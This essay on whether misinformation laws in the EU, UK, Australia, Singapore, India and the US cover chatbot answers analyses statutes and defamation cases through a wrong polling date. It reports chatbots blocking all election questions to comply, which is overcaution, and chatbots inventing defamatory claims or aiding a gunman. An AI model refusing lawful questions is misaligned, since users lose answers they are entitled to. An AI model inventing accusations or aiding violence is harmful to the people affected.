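The DSA's most persistent critics are Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee. In a July 2025 staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, they argue that the law pressures companies into suppressing lawful political speech. They add that because large platforms tend to use one set of rules worldwide, Americans lose speech that their constitution protects. In a second report, from February 2026, they use internal company documents to argue that the Commission spent years using nominally voluntary codes and meetings to press platforms to tighten their rules.

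One of the committee's examples comes from a workshop that the Commission held with companies in May 2025. In a hypothetical case used as a training exercise, a user replies to an anti-Muslim post with "we need to take back our country", and the reply is treated as illegal hate speech. The phrase is common in politics, and a regulator that encouraged companies to remove it regardless of context would be encouraging them to remove lawful speech. However, the exercise was not an order, and it concerned hatred rather than falsehood.

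The Commission replies that nothing in the DSA requires a company to remove lawful content, and that the law protects freedom of expression by letting users challenge removals. The first claim is correct about the text of the law. The Commission also points out that companies make nearly all their moderation decisions under their own terms of use, not on orders from authorities. This does less to answer the committee, which complains that companies rewrite those terms to please the Commission, because a count of official orders would not show whether they had done so.

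A better case for the Commission is that it asks companies to manage a risk and leaves the measures to them, subject to review by the EU courts. But companies must still persuade the Commission, a political body, that their measures are good enough. Verfassungsblog, which supports designation, calls the Commission's dual role as political body and sole enforcer a structural vulnerability. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of digital policy, gave critics an example in August 2024 when he wrote to Elon Musk about harmful content shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. The Commission later said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording.

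The dispute has since become part of trade policy. In February 2026 Verfassungsblog reported that the United States was preparing a trade investigation of the kind it had used to put tariffs on China, and that it had imposed visa bans on Breton and others over European technology regulation. This pressure could lead the Commission to treat OpenAI leniently to avoid tariffs, or to pursue it to show resolve, for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

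The objection that EU rules could affect Americans has some merit for chatbots. If OpenAI trained a restriction into its model, it could also affect users in Texas, whereas a filter could be applied only to EU users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not require a worldwide change, but a company may find it cheaper to maintain one model than two.

### What the Commission has enforced so far

Enforcement supports the Commission's account more than the committee's, though not on every point. In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, and gave three reasons, all concerning transparency. It said X sold "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, which could deceive users. It also said X's public archive of advertisements lacked information researchers needed to detect scams and other threats, and that X obstructed researchers'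 access to public data. Musk's supporters widely described the fine as a punishment for free speech, but fixing these problems did not require X to remove any false posts. The fine did not settle a wider investigation, opened in December 2023, that includes X's measures against illegal content and information manipulation.

Other cases have concerned different harms. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) describes enforcement focused on children's safety and addictive design. The Commission also accepted Meta's promises to make it easier to report illegal content and to contest moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The second promise could help users get lawful posts restored.

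A December 2026 case against Meta best shows how the Commission might one day judge ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram or take effective measures against them. The risk had stayed largely the same through the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission suggested measures in some detail, including checks on advertisers' identity, better reporting tools and training for reviewers, but did not name particular advertisements for removal. Meta can still reply before any final decision.

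The same method would work for election answers, although this case concerned scams, which are fraud rather than lawful falsehood. The Commission could find that OpenAI had recorded the same errors year after year without fixing them, and suggest official sources, tests in smaller languages or tighter safeguards. OpenAI could choose something else, but might have to prove that it worked as well.

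Two earlier steps by the Commission were more closely related to lawful political content. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly managed risks to elections, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote. The questions included manipulation of TikTok's recommendations and its policy on political advertising. In the spring of 2024 the Commission had also asked several large services about generative AI, and then sent Microsoft a binding demand for information about Bing. It was concerned about "hallucinations" (false answers that a model states confidently), deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The demand shows that the Commission considered false AI answers a matter for the DSA more than two years before it designated ChatGPT, although it was not a finding of wrongdoing.

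Companies may have restricted lawful speech even though none has been fined for lawful falsehood, because a company that gives in early avoids a fine. Evidence of whether OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT would be in its risk assessments, its correspondence with the Commission and any instructions it adds for European users. The public will see an edited version of the risk assessments but has no general right to see the correspondence or the instructions.

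## Would misinformation laws in other countries cover a chatbot?

Suppose a voter privately asks a chatbot when the election is, and the chatbot gives a date one day too late. The voter believes it and posts the date in a public Facebook group. In Singapore, a minister could order a correction of the post and probably of the chatbot's reply. The United Kingdom's main online safety law would most likely not address either.

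The results differ because of how legislators drafted the laws, mostly with social media in mind. Four details matter most:

- Whose speech the law covers: users' posts, a publisher's own statements or any communication.
- Whether a private reply to one person counts.
- Whether the speaker must know that the statement is false or intend harm.
- Who has to act: the speaker, the service that hosts the statement or the provider of the chatbot.

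### The United Kingdom: search and sharing

The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces these duties. The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, as Woodhouse (2026) notes in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The Act also makes it a crime for a person to send certain messages.

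These duties apply to user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post, and to search services, which search more than one website or database. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) says the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to the person using it, does not search multiple sites and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom (2026) added in February that even a regulated chatbot has no illegal-content duties for a one-to-one reply that involves neither a web search nor sharing with other users. Whether the wrong polling date is regulated can therefore depend on whether the chatbot searched the web before answering.

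The boundary is unclear even for products that do search. In November 2025, MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* reported that Ofcom had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, asks whether a company that sends queries to another company's search engine provides a search service or only uses one.

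A social network's duties depend on who posted the words. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, only content from users can count as "illegal content" on a user-to-user service. Taylor Wessing concludes that a network need not act on the output of a chatbot account that it runs itself. If Meta's own assistant gave a voter the wrong date on Facebook, the duty would apply only to a copy of the answer that the voter posted.

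Covering chatbots would make little difference when one gets a polling date wrong, because most false statements are not illegal. HSF Kramer's *What is illegal content and what are the key duties* (2024) lists false information offences, including state-backed disinformation, among the priority offences that services must guard against. Most other offences count as illegal content only if the victim or intended victim is an individual. An innocent mistake about a date is not an offence of either kind.

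Section 179 of the Act, the false communications offence, has been in force since January 2024 and comes closest to a general ban on lying online. It applies to someone who, without a reasonable excuse, sends information they know is false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm". The voter believed the date and intended no harm, so the post would not be a crime. Even a deliberate liar might not be guilty, since losing a vote is not obviously a psychological or physical harm. Section 114A of the Representation of the People Act 1983 covers that case by making it an offence to deceive people about how an election is run in order to keep them from voting. This offence also requires a person who intends to deceive.

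A provider would be even harder to prosecute under section 179. The Act does not treat the provider of an internet service as the sender of messages that pass through it. Parliament presumably had carriers and social networks in mind, and a prosecutor could argue that a company whose model composed the message did more than carry it. But the prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge and intent. Taylor Wessing notes that the Act allows a bot's output to amount to an offence without explaining how a bot could have the necessary state of mind. The firm finds intent easier to attribute when a bot follows fixed rules than when an AI model produces less predictable answers. A campaigner who scripts a bot to announce the wrong date clearly intends the lie, but nobody at a chatbot's provider decided that it should get the date wrong.

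The offence covers acts outside the UK only if the person is habitually resident in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, or the company is incorporated there. Prosecutors have used it sparingly. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, cites Crown Prosecution Service figures obtained by The Telegraph that show 23 prosecutions for false communications, while 292 people had been charged under the new communications offences as a whole.

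### What Britain's 2026 extension would add

The British government is now closing part of the gap for chatbots, largely because of images rather than misinformation. When Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people, Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service's creation of illegal images. In response, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

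On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and regulations will follow that year, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act for a user.

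The harms listed in Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) include child sexual abuse material, fraud, terrorist content and encouragement of suicide, but not misinformation. The power, as Wiggin, another law firm, quotes it, concerns "illegal AI-generated content" and the use of AI services for priority offences. The Act would cover more chatbots, but a false answer that is lawful today would stay lawful. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports criticism of the breadth of the power, which would let ministers amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. That gives ministers a good deal of control over providers' duties, but to punish false answers in general, they would first need another law making those answers illegal.

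Some members of Parliament wanted the law to go further. In July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, false claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) found little evidence that the Online Safety Act would have made a difference had it been fully in force, and called the Act already out of date on generative AI. The committee wanted platforms to show people less of what fact-checkers had found false and to report on "legal but harmful" content. But it also wrote that neither government nor private companies should be "arbiters of truth". These positions are compatible only if somebody independent does the checking, and a platform would still have to choose which checkers to trust.

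The UK government rejected a parliamentary committee's call for legislation on generative AI, according to PoliticsHome's *More Southport style attacks without action on misinformation, warns committee*. It resisted again when MPs renewed their calls in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). Its December proposals would regulate generative AI, but they don't cover the misinformation that had worried the committee.

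### Australia: a withdrawn bill and an older election law

Australia came closer to a law on misinformation as such. In September 2024 its government introduced a bill against false, misleading or deceptive information on digital platforms that was reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. According to the Parliament of Australia's summary of the *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*, the information also had to be "reasonably verifiable" as false, misleading or deceptive. That test would easily cover a wrong election date, but usually not an opinion about a prime minister.

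The bill did not require intent for misinformation, so an honest mistake could count. The services it covered included search engines, services that gather content from several sources, and services that connect users or let them share media. A chatbot that searched the web might have qualified, but one that answered only from its training did not fit any of these categories well.

Under the bill, content could count as misinformation even if it reached only one user, so a chatbot's reply would not have been excluded for being private. The harm threshold would have been more likely to exclude isolated errors. The bill listed harm to elections and public health, but the consequences had to be far-reaching for the community or severe for an individual. Giving one voter the wrong election date would hardly meet that test, but giving it to everyone in a city might.

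The bill would have placed the duty to act on platforms and would not have penalised the voter who posted the polling date. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 14, 2024-25*, platforms would have had to publish their policies on misinformation and the risks on their services. The Australian Communications and Media Authority could have approved binding industry codes or imposed standards, for example on reporting tools, links to authoritative information or support for fact-checkers. For the polling date, a link to the electoral commission would have been a natural measure.

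The Australian government said it had received more than 24,000 responses to an earlier draft and had strengthened the protections for free speech. Opponents still thought the definitions were too loose. The Parliament of Australia's *Nationals Senators Additional Comments* quotes a campaigner who warned that the definitions would let "unelected bureaucrats" act on their own biases. In November 2024, the government withdrew the bill because it lacked support in the Senate. In its statement on the *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*, the government accused the opposition of partisanship and said that 80% of Australians wanted action. It proposed rules on truth in political advertising and reforms on AI instead of the bill.

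Australia also has a voluntary industry code, which predates the bill. The Parliament of Australia's *Transparency, integrity and compliance measures for digital platform providers* records the regulator's concerns about how well it works.

Section 329 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act is much older than the bill and fits the polling date better. It forbids anyone, during the election period, to publish or distribute material that is likely to mislead a voter about casting a vote. It covers the internet and does not require an intention to deceive. A person has a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the material was misleading. The voter who posted the date might rely on that defence, although they could easily have checked the date with the electoral commission.

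It is unclear whether a provider publishes or distributes material when its chatbot replies to one person. If it does, the provider could say that it did not know about the mistake, but that defence would weaken if the chatbot kept repeating the error after someone had reported it. The section would then work much like a duty to correct errors after notice, with a court deciding whether the material was misleading.

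### Singapore: corrections without fault

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) has the widest wording of the laws compared here. Under section 3, a statement counts as communicated if it reaches "one or more end-users in Singapore" through the internet. A private answer to one voter meets that definition, as does a message in a closed chat group.

Any minister can have a correction direction issued if someone has communicated a false statement of fact and the minister thinks a direction is in the public interest. Under the Act, the public interest includes preventing influence on the outcome of an election. A statement counts as false if all or part of it is false or misleading. The recipient must publish a notice, which typically says that the statement is false and links to the government's version, but can usually leave the original up. The direction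 does not depend on fault, so the honest voter could have to correct the Facebook post. Facebook could also be directed to show a correction to people who had seen the post.

The provider's position is less certain. POFMA has separate directions for internet intermediaries, such as social networks, search engines and messaging services, which give users access to other people's material. A chatbot's own sentence does not come from another person in the usual way, so it is more natural to treat the provider as having communicated it. An ordinary correction direction could then apply. If an AI search product repeated the date from a website, the government could argue for either kind of direction.

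A minister is unlikely to hear of one wrong private reply, and one lost vote would rarely change the outcome of an election. The power would matter if a chatbot gave thousands of people the same wrong election date. A correction notice would still be harder to attach to a chat than to a post. The provider could notify everyone who had received the answer, if it could identify them, or show a notice above later answers about the election.

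POFMA also allows a direction to stop communicating a statement. A provider cannot be sure that its model will never repeat the claim in other words, so the safest way to comply would be to block all questions about the election date. Voters could then get a refusal, even though the law was designed to add a correction.

Criminal liability is narrower. Section 7 punishes people who communicate a falsehood that they know or have reason to believe is false, if it is likely to harm one of the listed interests. Individuals face up to five years in prison. The honest voter would probably not be liable. Another section makes it a crime to create or alter a bot in order to spread a false statement. That could apply to someone who set up a chatbot to send out wrong dates, but it would not apply to a general-purpose provider whose model made a mistake.

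A recipient who disputes a direction must first ask the minister to change or cancel it and can then appeal to the High Court. The court can set the direction aside if the statement was true or was an opinion, but the recipient normally has to comply in the meantime. During elections, the ministers' powers pass to senior officials they have appointed in advance. This is a sensible precaution, though the government still makes the first decision. The first direction, in November 2019, went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had written about the state's investments. He posted the correction.

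### India: Gemini, Modi and the fact-check unit

India's government has publicly objected to a chatbot answer that was not clearly false. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the reply violated India's rules for online intermediaries and several provisions of criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

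On 1 March the ministry advised companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory also warned against bias and threats to the electoral process. Chandrasekhar then said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and exempted startups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and kept the advice to label unreliable output.

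The legal basis was doubtful. The Information Technology Rules 2021 require intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing several kinds of content, including misinformation communicated "knowingly and intentionally". Gemini's answer reported a criticism that experts had made, and nobody at Google had knowingly stated a falsehood. It is also unclear whether Google is an intermediary for text that its own model generates. Indian law protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content, but removes that protection if they select or modify what they transmit. A provider without it would be subject to the ordinary law of defamation or public order, which does not generally prohibit false statements.

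The episode could still make a provider more careful about Modi. Google confirmed its worldwide block on election questions in the same month, but the American limits came first. The timing is therefore weak evidence that India caused the block.

India tried to give its government a formal role in deciding what was false. An April 2023 amendment required intermediaries to make reasonable efforts against content about the central government's business that the government's own fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". Intermediaries that left such content up risked losing their legal protection. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations challenged the rule, and two judges of the Bombay High Court split on the challenge in January 2024. In September a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, found that the rule violated the constitution's guarantees of equality and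 free speech and that its key terms were vague, and the court then struck it down.

The unit would have been poorly suited to correcting a wrong polling date, since an independent commission runs India's elections and they are arguably not the central government's business. The Gemini answer concerned the prime minister's policies, so it was closer to what the unit could have covered.

A further amendment, in force since 20 February 2026, regulates AI output directly. It requires labels on realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not on ordinary text, so a chatbot's written answer about the polling date does not need one. The amendment also cut the deadline for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. If an authority found the voter's post unlawful and ordered its removal, Facebook would have little time to check the order before complying. The voter would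 not have broken the rule on intentional misinformation, because they did not know the date was wrong.

### Who should decide that an answer is false?

A wrong polling date is a good case for having a law. The correct answer is public, and a voter who misses the election cannot vote later. No individual has been defamed, so nobody has an obvious reason to sue. A false answer about a vaccine raises the same problem if it persuades many people to avoid treatment. A chatbot's error can also be harder to correct than a false social media post. Other people can reply to a post, but a chatbot's answer is private, and the user may not know that anyone else received it. The Southport riots show how quickly false claims can contribute to violence, though most of those claims spread on social media.

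The case against these laws depends on who decides what counts as misinformation. India's fact-check unit would have judged criticism of the government that appointed it. Singapore's ministers can act before a court has considered the facts, and a legally required correction may discourage people from making a disputed claim that is true. An AI provider can also avoid the dispute by having its product decline to discuss the government, and it loses little by doing so. These dangers are small for a claim about an election date, which an official notice fixes, and much larger for a claim that a minister lied. A law that treats both as "misinformation" therefore gives officials more power than they need to deal with false polling dates.

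Requiring intent protects people who make honest mistakes, but it excludes almost every accidental chatbot error. A duty to correct false statements regardless of fault would cover those errors and need not punish anyone. Singapore has such a duty, but a minister makes the first decision. A legislature could instead limit the duty to statements about when, where and how to vote, and let a court or an independent election commission decide. Australia's section 329 is already similarly narrow and leaves the decision to a court, though a prosecution may come too late to help the voter.

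The table applies the laws to the polling date as they stood in December 2026.

| Law and status | Whose speech it covers | Wrong date in a private reply | Knowledge or intent | Who must act | Voter's honest post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act duties (in force; extension under consultation) | Users' content and search results | Outside without search; lawful in any case | Depends on the offence | Regulated service, for illegal content | Lawful |
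| UK false communications offence (in force) | Any message a person sends | Almost certainly no offence | Both required | Sender | No offence |
| Australian misinformation bill (withdrawn) | Content on covered platforms | Possibly covered if repeated widely | Not required for misinformation | Platform | Possibly covered; no penalty for the voter |
| Australian Electoral Act, section 329 (in force) | Anything published or distributed | Unclear | Not required; defence for reasonable ignorance | Publisher or distributor | Covered, with a possible defence |
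| Singapore's POFMA (in force) | Any online statement of fact | Covered; provider's role untested | Not required for a correction | Communicator or intermediary | Correction possible |
| India's IT Rules (in force, amended in 2026) | Mainly content that intermediaries carry | Probably outside | Required for misinformation | Intermediary | No breach by the voter; removal only if ordered |

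## Could a US law forbid a chatbot to state falsehoods?

A US court would almost certainly strike down a law that forbade chatbots to state falsehoods in general, because the First Amendment protects many false statements. American legislators would also have great difficulty copying Singapore's correction orders or Australia's withdrawn bill. Narrower laws have a better chance of surviving, and people whom a chatbot defames can already sue. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as speech, which affects how much freedom legislatures have to regulate it.

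### Lies and the First Amendment

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. The Stolen Valor Act made his lie a crime, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck the Act down by six votes to three.

Four of the six justices in the majority said that falsity alone does not put a statement outside the First Amendment, rejecting the government's argument that false statements have no constitutional value. Laws against fraud, perjury and defamation all require something more, such as harm to a person or to a court's work. Without that limit, the justices feared, the government could list subjects on which it would punish false statements.

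These four justices applied a test close to strict scrutiny, which courts use for most laws that target a message. The government must show a compelling interest and prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it. Few laws pass this test, as Lyons (2026) explains in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank. The other two justices in the majority used a milder test and still found the Act too broad. They were especially wary of laws against false claims about subjects such as history and the social sciences. Congress responded in 2013 with a narrower law, which punishes people who lie about a medal to get money or another benefit.

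A ban on chatbot falsehoods would probably fail strict scrutiny, though the government could try to distinguish *Alvarez*. The four justices thought the normal cure for a lie was a true reply, and suggested that a public database of medal winners would expose impostors. True replies work less well against a lie in a private chat, which nobody else sees. But the government could still publish the right information, test chatbots and announce the results, or require a link to an official source, and each of these would restrict less speech than a ban.

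Limiting the ban to politics would not make it constitutional. Ohio used to forbid false statements about candidates and had a state commission hear complaints. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck the law down, partly because it covered trivial falsehoods and because the commission might not rule until after the election.

The novelty of chatbots doesn't help the government much either. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. It held that the basic principles of free speech apply to new media and refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for violent games. California also had to show that the games caused harm, but its studies showed at most a correlation. A legislature would need better evidence that false chatbot answers cause harm. The audits of election answers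 disagree so widely that both sides could cite some of them.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could remove or demote posts. A majority of the Supreme Court wrote that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies heavily on this passage but concedes that the Court did not strictly need it, since the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts on other grounds. If the passage applies to chatbots, a state cannot dictate which views a provider trains its model to present. A ban on falsehood would come close to doing so on disputed subjects, because an official would have to decide which view is true.

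### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

All of this assumes that a chatbot's answer is speech. The leading case on that point arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, which argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

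Judge Anne Conway ruled on the argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer vendor had once challenged a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, because the company had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how it resembled them in relevant ways. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company lets a language model determine what is hateful.

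In *Garcia*, Conway left the question of whether AI output is protected for a later stage, which the case never reached. Some accounts go too far by treating the decision as a ruling that AI output has no protection. Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law journal, that the parties settled in January 2026 and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

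TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had filed a brief in the case that argued against protecting model output as speech. The clinic argued that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It also pointed out that copyright law does not protect works without a human author, and warned that treating output as speech would stop legislatures from dealing with the harms of language models.

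In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) replies that courts have never required a human author at the moment the words are produced. The games in *Brown* produced their scenes in response to the player. Courts have also protected computer code, recipes and instruction manuals, so it would be odd to protect a silent armband but not a paragraph that answers a question. The copyright comparison is also weak, because copyright decides who owns a work, and a reader can have an interest in a text that nobody owns.

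It is harder to decide whose speech a chatbot's output would be. Barthold suggests it would be the provider's, since the provider selects the training data, sets the goals of training and writes the rules for refusals. This fits xAI's rule about sources on Musk and Trump very well, because someone at the company chose what Grok should leave out. A state that banned or required such a rule would be controlling an editorial decision. Barthold's view fits a wrong polling date less well, since nobody at the provider chose the date.

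Barthold thinks a human choice anywhere in the process that produces a chatbot's answer is enough to make the answer speech. The organisers of a parade have First Amendment protection even if they let everyone march, and Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. But Pollock wanted the splashes, whereas no provider wants its chatbot to give a wrong date. That difference probably matters more for blame than for whether the answer is speech, because a newspaper's misprint is also speech.

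Sometimes the user is better seen as the speaker, as when a protester hands out a flyer that a chatbot drafted. A law that punished the chatbot's provider for falsehoods in such flyers would restrict what the protester could say.

The third theory rests on the rights of readers, so it does not require a speaker with rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request foreign communist propaganda from the post office before it would be delivered. The foreign governments that sent the material had doubtful rights of their own, so the Court relied on the rights of the people who wanted to read it. Dobson Santiago argues that the same reasoning covers a chatbot's user, who reads the answer and decides whether to believe it. One advantage of this theory is that courts would not have to revisit it each time models improve.

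The listener theory seems not to protect false answers, since a voter who asks for the polling date has no interest in receiving the wrong one. *Smith v. California* (1959) provides most of the argument for protecting them. Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, under an ordinance that applied whether or not he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. This effect is collateral censorship, though the Court didn't use the term. A chatbot provider liable for every false answer would likewise withhold some true ones, which its users do have an interest in receiving.

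Supporters of protecting chatbot output also fear what officials could do if it were unprotected. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), warns that the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems provide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives an example from an interview, a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. This risk is a good reason to give output some protection, but it doesn't show how much protection a factual error such as a wrong date deserves.

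Full protection also has drawbacks. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, agrees that current doctrine protects AI-generated content, including much political misinformation, but regrets this. Mei fears that the First Amendment is becoming a general veto on laws meant to protect elections and children. Dobson Santiago cites the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier for a related worry, that companies use free-speech claims to escape ordinary economic regulation.

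Courts have mostly avoided the question since *Garcia*. In April 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to suspend one user's access to ChatGPT. OpenAI said the order might affect the user's First Amendment rights, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law barring sex offenders from social media. According to Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog, the judge did not discuss this argument.

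### Treating the answer as a product

Garcia's lawyers tried to avoid the First Amendment by suing over the product's design. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on her case, the complaint alleged that the company recklessly designed a human-like product and marketed it to children. Conway let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

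Lyons thinks this distinction fails on the facts of *Garcia*, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. Barthold adds that books and films are products too, and that a dangerous message does not make a book defective. Dobson Santiago would keep the distinction but admits it is fragile. A missing age check is a design fault, but if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the fault is in what the chatbot says.

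False answers are even harder to fit into product law, because the defect would be that a sentence is false. A federal appeals court faced a similar claim in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book and found that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot's answer about a polling date is somewhat like a chart, but its answer about whether a minister lied is much closer to a book.

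Even so, support for holding companies liable is growing. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their chatbots cause. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, making many claims like those states had brought against Meta. In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI's defence is that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting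 Suit*).

The Florida suit is about dangerous help, not misinformation. But if courts accept that harmful answers can be design defects, people who followed false medical advice will make the same argument.

### Falsehoods that the law already punishes

Even supporters of protection agree that the First Amendment does not protect some false speech. Lyons gives defamation as the main example. Fraud is another, so a swindler who has a chatbot write fake investment reports commits the same offence as one who writes them himself. Misleading advertising is also unprotected, and a shop could not defend false prices by saying its chatbot made them up.

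Consumer law also covers what a provider says about its own product. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's safety, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. A court can find that a company oversold its chatbot's safety or accuracy without treating each wrong answer as unlawful, so such a claim is easier to reconcile with the First Amendment.

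Defamation is the best-tested legal claim against false answers themselves, but public figures rarely find it easy to win because the Constitution requires them to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to show at least negligence. Both standards are hard to apply to a chatbot, because the model has no state of mind in the legal sense and its makers have usually never seen the statement.

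Mark Walters, a radio host, lost the first major American defamation case over a chatbot's answer to reach a judgment. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the circumstances of the exchange. It also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice and could not recover damages. He argued that OpenAI knew its product sometimes invented things, but he had no evidence that anyone there knew this answer would probably be false.

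Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had more success with a suit he filed against Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, leaving no ruling for other plaintiffs to use, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on AI bias.

In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a fictitious criminal record. Google did not claim that any of the statements were true. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says the decision could leave Google liable for the statements, but Starbuck has not yet had to prove anything. Delaware lets a case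 proceed if success is merely conceivable. Adams also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed, for this motion only, that it can.

Two pieces of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot, which allegedly told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered a bias against people its executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly accuse the chatbot of habitually stating falsehoods and then rely on its statements. Adams accepted both claims for now because she could not rule out that the system tracked its users and had information about its own design. A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence, but Google's logs should soon show whether the number is right.

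Starbuck's warnings to Google are much better evidence, and Walters had nothing comparable. Starbuck had complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in 2023 and 2024, and his letters reached the company's legal department shortly before the 22 statements appeared. To win, he must show that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or acted recklessly. A letter that identified the false claims could have given them that knowledge, if it reached them and they could have acted on it.

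*Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) includes a suit against Google by LTL LED, a Minnesota solar company. The company alleges that a Google AI summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. Unlike a public figure, a private company like this would probably not have to prove actual malice, so its case could be easier to win than Starbuck's.

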